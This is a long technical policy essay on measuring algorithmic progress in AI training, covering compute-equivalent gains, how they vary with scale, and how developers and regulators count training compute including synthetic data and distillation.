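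The other objection is that the figure could give away research secrets. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In April, Anthropic had similarly attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research and withheld the details.

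Still, Anthropic let METR publish the overall speed-up, its interval and the finding that faster compute growth was not the cause, but withheld the explanation. A single compute-equivalent gain is more like the published findings than the withheld explanation. The FLOP counts behind the gain are more sensitive. A rival that learns a known score now takes 2.5e23 FLOP can compare that with its own recipe and see whether it is behind. Reporting only the ratio protects the company better, but then nobody outside can check the calculation.

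### Weaknesses of the outside estimates

Researchers agree that algorithmic progress is fast, but their estimates of its rate vary widely. The error bars on the pre-training estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. At 1.1x, the compute needed for a given capability takes 24 years to fall tenfold, and at 300x it takes about five months. Even Epoch AI's own 80% interval implies anywhere from about seven months to more than three years. That range is too wide for a government to judge how long a rule based on training compute will keep covering the models it is meant to cover.

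Much of the uncertainty comes from missing data. Developers often don't publish training compute, and there are hardly any public figures for post-training compute. With few models at each capability level, one pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million times. An early version of MIRI's analysis estimated a gain of around 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

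More data would not fix every problem. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the quality of recipes depends only on the date, so every developer in a given year has equally good recipes. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that under this assumption Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025. The assumption matters because companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their recipes are.

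Whitfill simplifies the problem to training data alone. The estimated rate of progress is then a ratio:

rate of progress = (yearly improvement in log loss) / β

Here β measures how much loss improves with more data. Suppose a company with a better recipe needs less data to release a leading model, so it stops scaling early. The best recipes then go with smaller datasets, which makes the estimate of β too low. Dividing by that estimate makes progress look too fast. If the companies with the best recipes also have the most data, progress looks too slow.

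Whitfill tested this on simulated losses, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the Ho study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when better recipes tended to be used with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed recipes vary between companies, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

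Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate. They estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that keep the recipe fixed put it at around 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference means that they overstated the rate about ninefold, so growth of 3 times a year would become about 1.13 times a year, and a halving time of eight months would become six years. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.13 is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons such as gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3. But a co-author of the Ho study, writing for Epoch AI, called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

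To remove the bias, Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher sets the compute or the recipe, so that neither depends on the other. A company runs such an experiment when it trains its old and new recipes on compute budgets it fixed in advance. This is the best argument for reference runs to come from the work on outside estimates, because collecting more released models doesn't remove the bias.

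Slope measures have a different weakness. Like any finished model's test score, they don't separate a better recipe from more compute. METR could rule out faster compute growth because it had the company's compute records, which outsiders don't have. Even then, it published a speed-up in index points, which readers can't convert into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how Anthropic's index rises with compute.

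### What only the company can measure

However many released models outsiders collect, they can't learn some things from them, such as how an old recipe would have performed with more compute. Companies almost always change the recipe and the compute together, so released models don't show, as Epoch AI notes, what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time. OpenAI could find out by training that model. A fixed-capability test instead measures how little compute today's recipe would need to match GPT-4.

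Outsiders also can't isolate one company's rate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's method tracks the most efficient model from any developer, so a company that doubled its pace while still behind the leader would not affect the trend. Ho and colleagues' method assumes that every developer improves at the same rate. A safety threshold for a single company requires that company's own figure.

Public models also leave out a company's unreleased work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026, and METR counted them in its estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. With the internal models included, that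 reading is no longer reasonable. A quarterly reference test would not have to wait for a release.

Post-training is the largest gap in the public estimates, and a company could fill it by setting a benchmark target and counting all of its own post-training compute. The test would be most useful if it compared old and new recipes at the size of the company's flagship model. A company is least likely to run that version, because training a model that size with the old recipe would cost about as much as training the flagship did.

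## Whether a gain measured at one scale holds at another

A reference run usually uses much less compute than a developer's flagship model, so applying its result to the flagship assumes that the gain stays the same as compute grows. This is true of some changes to the training recipe, but others save far more compute in a large run than in a small one, and a few save less.

### Parallel and diverging curves

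A model's reducible loss is the part of its loss that better training could still remove, which equals its loss minus the irreducible loss. Suppose the old recipe's reducible loss after training with compute C is a·C^(−α), and the new recipe's is b·C^(−β). The exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls as compute grows, and a and b set the height of each curve.

If a developer trains a model with the new recipe and compute C, the old recipe needs some other amount X to reach the same loss. The two losses match when a·X^(−α) = b·C^(−β), so X = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α). Dividing X by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

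gain = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks with compute, and the new recipe eventually becomes worse than the old one.

In the worked example from the first section, a flagship trained with 1e25 FLOP had an effective compute of 4e25, based on a gain of 4 measured at 2.5e23 FLOP. That figure is correct only if the two curves are parallel, meaning the gain is the same at both scales. If the exponent on C were 0.39, roughly the value researchers have measured for one change of architecture, the gain at 1e25 FLOP would be about 17 and the effective compute 1.7e26.

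### From LSTMs to Transformers

That change was the switch from LSTMs, which dominated language modelling until the Transformer appeared in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They used the same web text and tokenizer for all the models and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They kept the runs that reached the lowest loss for their compute and fitted curves to those that used at least 1e16 FLOP. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the Transformers.

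The gain therefore grows with scale. It is 7.9, as given earlier, at a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 1e15 FLOP, and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 3e16 FLOP. In the first version of the study, which most other accounts quote, these gains were 6.3 and 26.

Two gains are enough to estimate the exponent on C. In the first version, the gain grew by a factor of about 4.1 while compute grew by a factor of 30, so the exponent is log(4.1)/log(30), or about 0.42. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. If this trend continued up to 1e23 FLOP, the gain would be about 13,600. The revised figures give an exponent of about 0.38 and a gain of about 9,000 at that scale.

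Gundlach and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how much algorithms had improved since the LSTM, assuming that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and data, described below, accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used because gains multiply. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gave a total of 6,930 for 2023, about twice the revised figure, and the first version of the paper put the total for 2025 at 21,400.

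Forethought compares that 21,400-fold gain with the gain at a fixed 1e18 FLOP, which is only 155-fold. Efficiency doubled about every seven months by the first measure and about every thirteen by the second. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, so it is weak evidence of how fast developers have found new improvements since then.

This would help explain a puzzle about the fast rates that outside researchers have estimated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that a tenfold improvement every year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. The two models don't look different enough to account for a gain that large. If a few improvements become more valuable as compute grows, developers can get large gains from them just by training larger models.

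Older results are also weak evidence that the curves diverge. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the Transformer's gain from the translation results its inventors published in 2017. The smaller Transformer used 3.3e18 FLOP, and a comparable older system used 7.7e19, or 23 times as much. The larger Transformer used 2.3e19 FLOP, and its closest rival used 1.2e21, or 52 times as much. These two ratios imply an exponent of 0.42, the same as in the first version of the later study. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two rivals were different systems and neither was a plain LSTM.

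### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

A small change in an exponent estimated from tiny models can greatly change predictions for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, a shift of less than 0.007. When they held the curves in place at 1e16 FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, which also moved the curves within the range of the experiments, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The statistical uncertainty in each exponent was much smaller, at most 0.001, but the researchers consider tuning, the choice of data and the estimate of irreducible loss to be larger sources of error. Changing the irreducible loss affected the total much less than changing the exponents did. The same two algorithmic changes accounted for most of the total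 in every version of the test.

The comparison is weaker on the LSTM side. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer runs in the first version went up to about 1e18 FLOP, while the LSTM runs stopped short of 1e17. A gain of 26 at 3e16 FLOP means that an LSTM would need almost 8e17 FLOP to match the Transformer, more than any LSTM run used. So even the second of the two measured gains seems to depend partly on extrapolating the LSTM's fitted curve, before any extrapolation to 1e23.

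The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the old recipe. Gundlach and colleagues first trained the LSTM with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data, using settings recommended by a strong 2017 study. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute, as much as the gain from the LSTM to the Transformer at the smaller scale. They acknowledge that there is little literature on scaling LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap with the Transformer or even change the slope of the LSTM's curve.

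Apple's *Large scale RNNs* may already provide such settings. It describes a way to train recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, in parallel, which makes large versions practical. The adapted LSTMs predicted text about as well as the kind of Transformer they were compared with. They differ from the plain LSTMs of the earlier experiments, so this result doesn't refute the measured exponents, but it shows that a gain over an old recipe can shrink when someone improves the old recipe.

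Epoch AI's author objects mainly to how far the results are extrapolated, since the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The author also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain with better data than with scale-dependent architectures. I am convinced by the evidence that the LSTM and Transformer curves diverge, but not by any particular figure for the gain at 1e23 FLOP.

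### A case where small runs misled developers

The balance between parameters and data is a cleaner example, because the gain can be calculated over the whole range of scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a rule that parameters and data should grow together, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model trained to test it. Later work traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small size of its test models. A scaling rule estimated from small runs had therefore led developers to train their largest models inefficiently.

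Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that a developer saves by switching from the first rule to the second. They assumed DeepMind's equation for loss was correct and calculated the loss each rule would give at a given amount of compute. The table shows what their formulas give at four scales.

| Training compute | 2020 rule | 2022 rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
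| 1e19 FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 8 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| 1e23 FLOP | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 |
| 1e24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

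At 1e19 FLOP the two rules produce nearly the same model, so a developer that ran its reference test at that scale would have reported little or no gain from one of the most valuable discoveries of the period. The actual saving at the frontier was probably smaller than the table suggests, because some developers may not have followed the 2020 rule closely, though nobody knows how many. Ho and colleagues, cited earlier, estimated the saving at a factor of 2 to 4.

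This gain doesn't follow a power law in C either. The same formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 1e16 FLOP, which falls to about 1 at 1e19 FLOP and then rises again. A developer that tested the new rule at 1e16 and 1e18 FLOP and extended the trend would have concluded that it was worse than the old one at large scale.

### Gains that stay the same

Most of the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale. They compared their modern Transformer with a "retro" version that used older choices for the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. As with the whole change from the LSTM, multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain, giving 3.55 when the measured figure was 1.33. The researchers compare this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine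 would perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines alone have improved.

The fitted exponents were 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, close enough that the two scaling curves look parallel on a chart. Taken literally, though, this small difference would multiply the gain by about 2.3 over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments can't show whether the difference is real, so a developer whose reference runs use a hundred-millionth of its flagship's compute could still misstate the gain by a factor of two.

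Optimisers are a more encouraging case. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between Transformers trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, and with an older method. The gain from Muon, a newer optimiser, also carried over to larger models, although the method had to be changed. Researchers developed Muon in 2024 for public contests in training a very small language model quickly. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, a standard version of Adam, in much larger runs. Moonshot's engineers first had to add weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and adjust the size of the updates to different parts of the network. The company later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

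### Mixture-of-experts and attention

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other researchers' results for this design, using a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary (dense) Transformer, and did not test the design themselves.

A constant factor of 2 is probably too low for large models. Forethought cites two scaling studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 1e22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 1e20 FLOP. The studies disagree badly, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale, but in both the gain was above 2 and kept rising with compute.

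A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post by the researchers, suggested why comparisons might understate the gain. From experiments that compared models at equal compute, the commenter estimated a gain of about 3 times when each token uses one eighth of the parameters, and about 6 times when it uses one thirty-second. To get these gains, a developer must train on 3 or 6 times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model needs. A comparison that trains both designs on the same schedule will therefore miss much of the benefit, as could a reference run in which a developer changed only the architecture.

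Sanderson and colleagues tested scale dependence more directly by adding techniques one at a time to two GPT-2-style models, one with about 50 million parameters and the other with about 110 million. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach a given loss. A gain above 1 means the technique saved compute.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
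|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The researchers classify the first two techniques as compute-dependent because they increased the compute needed in the smaller model and left it roughly unchanged in the larger one. They classify the others as compute-independent because these helped at both sizes. But the second group's gains fell noticeably, and the combined gain almost halved, when the model slightly more than doubled in size. If the trend is real, a developer that tests such improvements only in small models would overstate their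 value in large ones.

The experiments are weak evidence in either direction. They cover only two model sizes, and the larger model was trained for only 50,000 steps, while a full run would take about 600,000. The figures for the first two techniques are also hard to reconcile with the reported losses. Both techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. A critic responding to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post that summarises the work, argued that the experiments don't show whether gains depend on compute. The critic added that the three largest advances the researchers identified were first developed at tiny scale, and that careful scaling analysis might have predicted their value from small experiments.

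In reference runs, a technique's gain can vary with scale and still be predictable, as long as the developer measures how it changes with compute.

### Data that helps small models more

Gains from better data can also shrink at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, argues that removing low-quality text helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If this holds at the scale of flagship models, a small reference run would include a gain from data filtering that the developer's best model doesn't get.

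There is less evidence on data than on architectures. Gundlach and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, cite a large comparison whose creators claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset, although most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Those tests used 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP, much less than a flagship run. Data quality can also change the slope of a scaling curve, in which case a single factor would describe the gain poorly at any scale.

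Whether a small test understates or overstates a gain depends on what the developer changed. It understates the value of the Transformer, of a better balance between parameters and training data, and probably of mixture-of-experts. It may overstate the value of data filtering. In a total for the whole training recipe, these errors may partly cancel.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Even with perfect measurements, a developer can get very different rates of progress depending on which recipe it uses as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that use the same recipe, including mixture-of-experts, with more compute each year. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with model size. The gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x, so its growth rate is zero.

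The zero result depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts being the same at every scale. If the gain grows with compute, as the studies cited by Forethought suggest, the second baseline would also show progress when there were no new ideas.

A fixed baseline compares every new recipe with the same old one, while a moving baseline compares it with the previous recipe. Suppose recipe 1 has a gain of g₁ over recipe 0, and recipe 2 has a gain of g₂ over recipe 1. A model trained with recipe 2 and compute C would need C·g₂(C) with recipe 1. The gain over recipe 0 is therefore

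g₂(C) · g₁(C·g₂(C))

The second factor is recipe 1's gain at the larger amount of compute, not at the amount where the developer first measured it. Multiplying the yearly gains from a moving baseline gives the same total as a fixed baseline only if g₁ does not depend on scale. If g₁ grows with scale, the fixed baseline gives a higher total.

A moving baseline is more useful for judging whether AI is speeding up the discovery of better recipes, because with a fixed one, a company that suddenly bought more chips could appear to have accelerated its research. A fixed baseline is the right choice for estimating how capable a flagship is compared with older models, since the larger gain at scale is a real benefit. METR's forecasting study, described earlier, also measured against the older recipe.

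A fixed-capability test avoids the false progress in the Transformer example, because an unchanged recipe needs the same compute to reach the same target. But the test falls further below the frontier's scale over time. Suppose a developer first reaches the target with 1e24 FLOP, and its flagship uses 1e25. If the compute needed for the target falls 2.5 times a year while flagship compute grows 4.1 times, the ratio between them grows about tenfold every year. After three years the reference run uses about 6e22 FLOP and the flagship about 7e26, roughly 10,000 times as much. With a fixed compute budget, the ratio grows more slowly because only the flagship's compute changes, but after three years the flagship would still use almost 700 times as much compute as the reference run.

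A developer could raise the target every year or two to keep up. It would then need to run the old and new targets at least once with the same recipe, or results from before and after the change would not be comparable.

The scale at which a gain is measured matters to governments too. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall came from training at ever larger scales, progress under a cap would be slower, and the cap would stay effective for longer than its supporters expect. To judge this, a government would need the gain measured at or below the cap, not at the scale of the largest flagship.

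### Reporting at several scales

Developers could answer much of this objection by running the old and new recipes at several compute budgets and reporting the gain at each. For example, if a developer measures a gain of 4 at 1e22 FLOP and 5 at 1e24, and the gain follows a power law, it will rise by another quarter to 6.25 at 1e26. If each measurement could be off by 10%, the prediction ranges from 4.6 to 8.4, which is still a usable estimate.

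If the same measurements came from runs at 1e16 and 1e18 FLOP, the prediction for 1e26 would range from 4.9 to 30. The number of scales therefore matters less than how close the largest one is to the flagship. A third or fourth budget would show whether the gain really follows a power law, and the balance between parameters and data shows why this is worth checking. Smaller runs add little to the compute needed for the largest run, which still has to be large.

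Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer will want to identify these before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so it may already have suitable scaling curves. However, the curves may cover individual changes and not the whole recipe, and the developer might have stopped testing the old recipe at a scale where it was clearly worse than the new one.

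A developer would also need to state which recipe the compute refers to. On the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1e23 FLOP, while a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 1e23 FLOP using about 650 times less compute. Both figures are correct gains at 1e23 FLOP, and they differ because the first comparison involves an LSTM trained with nearly 1e27 FLOP. For recipes a year apart, the two figures would be much closer, but they would be equal only if the curves were parallel.

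### Reinforcement learning

The most important gap concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers now rely on it for much of the improvement in reasoning, but nobody has published a function relating its compute-equivalent gain to the amount of compute. Ho and Berg, in a 2025 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that moving from ordinary to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but this single estimate doesn't show how the gain changes with scale.

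The gain may grow with scale, because a model that almost never solves a task gives the training process almost nothing to reinforce. Forethought notes that small models reach a much lower ceiling than large ones when developers train them with reinforcement learning. Similarly, Epoch AI's author says reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became valuable at the scale of GPT-4. The author also cites a 2025 experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so one multiplier could not describe the gains.

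This would be hard to measure even with a developer's full cooperation. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on earlier choices about data, pre-training and intermediate stages of training. A developer doing a reference run would have to choose whether to apply a new method to an old base model or a new one, and the two could give different gains. Much of the value of reinforcement learning may come from improving a model on tasks unlike those it trained on, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. A benchmark close to the training tasks could show a large gain at every scale and still miss the improvement on other tasks.

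A Forethought author thinks reinforcement learning and other important post-training techniques are likely to be strongly scale-dependent, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Developers may have such evidence in their own records. Until they publish it, a gain that includes post-training and was measured on a small model can be treated only as a result for that model.

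## Whether two developers' figures mean the same thing

When two developers run the same kind of reference test at about the same scale, the ratio between the compute figures they report shows whose recipe is more efficient only if both aimed at the same target and counted the same operations. No common standard requires them to do either. Equally good recipes can therefore produce figures that differ by more than threefold, the gain Ho and colleagues estimate for a typical year.

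### The target

Loss depends on the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), even though it looks like the more exact target. Developers usually state loss per token, which is a model's total penalty on a passage divided by the number of tokens. A tokeniser that cuts the passage into more tokens therefore gives a lower loss for the same total penalty. If one tokeniser makes 1,000 tokens from a passage, a model with a loss of 2.40 has a total penalty of 2,400. An equally good model whose tokeniser makes 1,026 tokens from the same passage has a loss of 2.34. On the scaling curve in the first section, a fall from 2.40 to 2.34 was worth a gain of just under 4, but here the fall comes entirely from a tokeniser that makes 2.6% more tokens.

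Dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens solves that problem, but the choice of test text still matters. Some text is harder to predict, and a developer that trains on a lot of code will do well on a test that contains code. If each developer tests on a held-back part of its own training data, the two losses are hardly comparable. Using the same public test text avoids this, but one developer's training data may contain copies of it when the other's does not.

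Benchmark scores don't depend on the tokeniser because they are based on the model's answers. However, near the top of a benchmark, two models whose scores differ by only a few questions may have used very different amounts of compute. Setting the target at a mid-range score avoids this problem, but a developer may then reach it with little compute by training on tasks similar to the benchmark's.

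*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Models used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. By fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data (text written by an AI model), researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. These small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects. A developer with a GSM8K target of 60% would report a very large gain from this technique, much larger than that of a developer whose target is averaged over many subjects.

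The choice between loss and a benchmark matters even more for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated for Epoch AI in August 2025 came from benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A developer using a loss target would have measured almost none of it. Part of the gain also comes from compute the model uses during the test, which a training figure leaves out. A developer that lets its model write ten times as much before answering may reach the same score with less training.

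### Rules for counting compute

Rules for counting training compute already exist because laws use it as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its developer then has extra safety duties. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to count compute towards that threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

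The industry's own answer is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum, a group of leading AI developers, recommends seven principles:

- Count every numerical operation the same, whatever its precision.
- Calculate the total either from the model's architecture or from chip time and peak chip speed, depending on the context.
- Leave out recomputation, in which a developer calculates intermediate values a second time to save memory.
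- Leave out versions and branches of the model that the developer discards.
- Treat separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together.
- Accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%.
- Report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

The last principle matters little for a reference run, which normally produces one model. The others would apply almost unchanged. But the Forum doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, and these can change a count the most.

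The Commission starts from the broader rule that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The table compares the three approaches.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
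|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count in full | Count in full | Count in full |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Leave out discarded versions | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Count if the data is private, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Distillation | Not mentioned | Leave out the training of the larger model | Count the larger model's outputs if the smaller one learns from its probabilities |
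| Tolerance | Approximations under 5% | Error of up to 30% | Up to 20% of compute may go without detailed tracking |

Erben and colleagues still list distillation and synthetic data as open problems, so they expect their proposed column to change. They also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to favour techniques that fall outside it.

### Data that took compute to make

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and that training it took 3% of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, that is a saving of about 33 times. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute, so there was no saving when both are counted.

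Neither figure is wrong. The first is the compute needed by someone who already has BERT, and the second is the compute needed by someone starting from nothing. Even for someone who has BERT, the first figure slightly overstates DistilBERT's efficiency, because DistilBERT fell short of BERT's level. If the target had been BERT's own score, the gain would be undefined. With the target at 97% of BERT's capabilities, BERT's original recipe might also have reached it with less than BERT's full compute.

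Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller, distilled model. As Epoch AI notes, this understates the compute behind that model, which then looks like an efficiency gain. The Commission's rule has the same effect because it leaves out the training of the larger model. There is a practical reason to leave it out. A large model may produce many smaller ones and also serve customers, so adding its whole training run to each smaller model's figure would count the same compute many times.

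Synthetic data raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because it may account for much of the progress that outsiders have measured. Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers used to train on raw web text and now use heavily processed and often synthetic data, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which reached high scores for their size after training on synthetic text.

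Epoch AI's author finds the argument plausible but not conclusive. He and his colleagues attributed most of the past progress they estimated to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the calculation could reverse that result. Some researchers also tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

If Millidge is right, differences between two developers' figures partly reflect their data budgets. A developer can pay experts to write training examples, which uses no FLOP, or have a model write them, which may use a great deal. It can also buy them from a supplier that doesn't disclose how it made them. Erben and colleagues argue that a counting rule should treat in-house and purchased data alike. The Commission's rule instead distinguishes private from public data, so a developer that buys private synthetic data would need to get a compute figure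 from the seller.

The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, described in the first section, combines several sources of improvement in one number. A gain of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to between 32 and about 3,100 times over five years. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on newer data, the total includes gains from reasoning and data as well as architecture. It would also include any benefit from learning from larger models, without counting the compute OpenAI used to train those models.

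### A fourfold lead that depends on the count

Suppose developer A reaches a target score with 2e24 FLOP, training on ordinary web text. Developer B reaches it with 5e23 FLOP, training on synthetic data that took another 1.2e24 FLOP to generate. B is four times as efficient as A if only training compute is counted. Including the compute used to generate the data brings B's total to 1.7e24 FLOP, which makes it about 1.2 times as efficient.

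B also needed a model to write the data. Suppose training that model took 1e25 FLOP. The table compares B with A as the count grows to include this compute.

| What B counts | B's total | A's compute divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 5e23 | 4.0 |
| Final run and data generation | 1.7e24 | 1.2 |
| The above and a tenth of the data-writing model's training | 2.7e24 | 0.74 |
| The above and all of that model's training | 1.17e25 | 0.17 |

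Under the Commission's rules, the second row applies if B keeps its data private. If B publishes the data, generating it no longer counts and B's lead returns to 4, although B has done the same work. The Commission reasons that once synthetic data is public, developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason applies to a developer that downloads the data without knowing its origin, but not to B, which knows where its own data came from. Under the proposal by Erben and colleagues, B's lead would be 4 whether or not it published the data, provided other models could reuse the data.

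The figures also depend on whether developers count discarded samples. If B generated ten samples for every one it kept and counted only the ones it kept, the generation would appear to take 1.2e23 FLOP, and B's lead would be 3.2. The Commission avoids this by counting every sample. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to make the selection.

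None of the three approaches divides the compute used to generate a dataset among the models trained on it. If B trains ten models on the same data, it could fairly assign a tenth of the generation compute to each, and its lead in the reference test would be 3.2 again. The appropriate count depends on what a government wants to know. The final run's compute is enough to predict how much compute others would need to match B if its data leaked. The government needs the total, including data generation, to judge whether B's researchers have found a better method or B has only moved compute from training to data generation.

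### Post-training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so a developer that counted only pre-training would have made a small error. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 3.5e23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, they estimate that post-training was about 20% of the total. Leaving out post-training would make that model look 1.25 times as efficient as it was.

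The error from leaving out post-training compute is small next to the gains from post-training. Davidson and colleagues usually found a gain of 5 to 30 times for a single post-training technique. A developer that includes these gains in its score and omits their compute will overstate its efficiency. But for a model like DeepSeek-R1, most of the reported gain would remain if that compute were counted.

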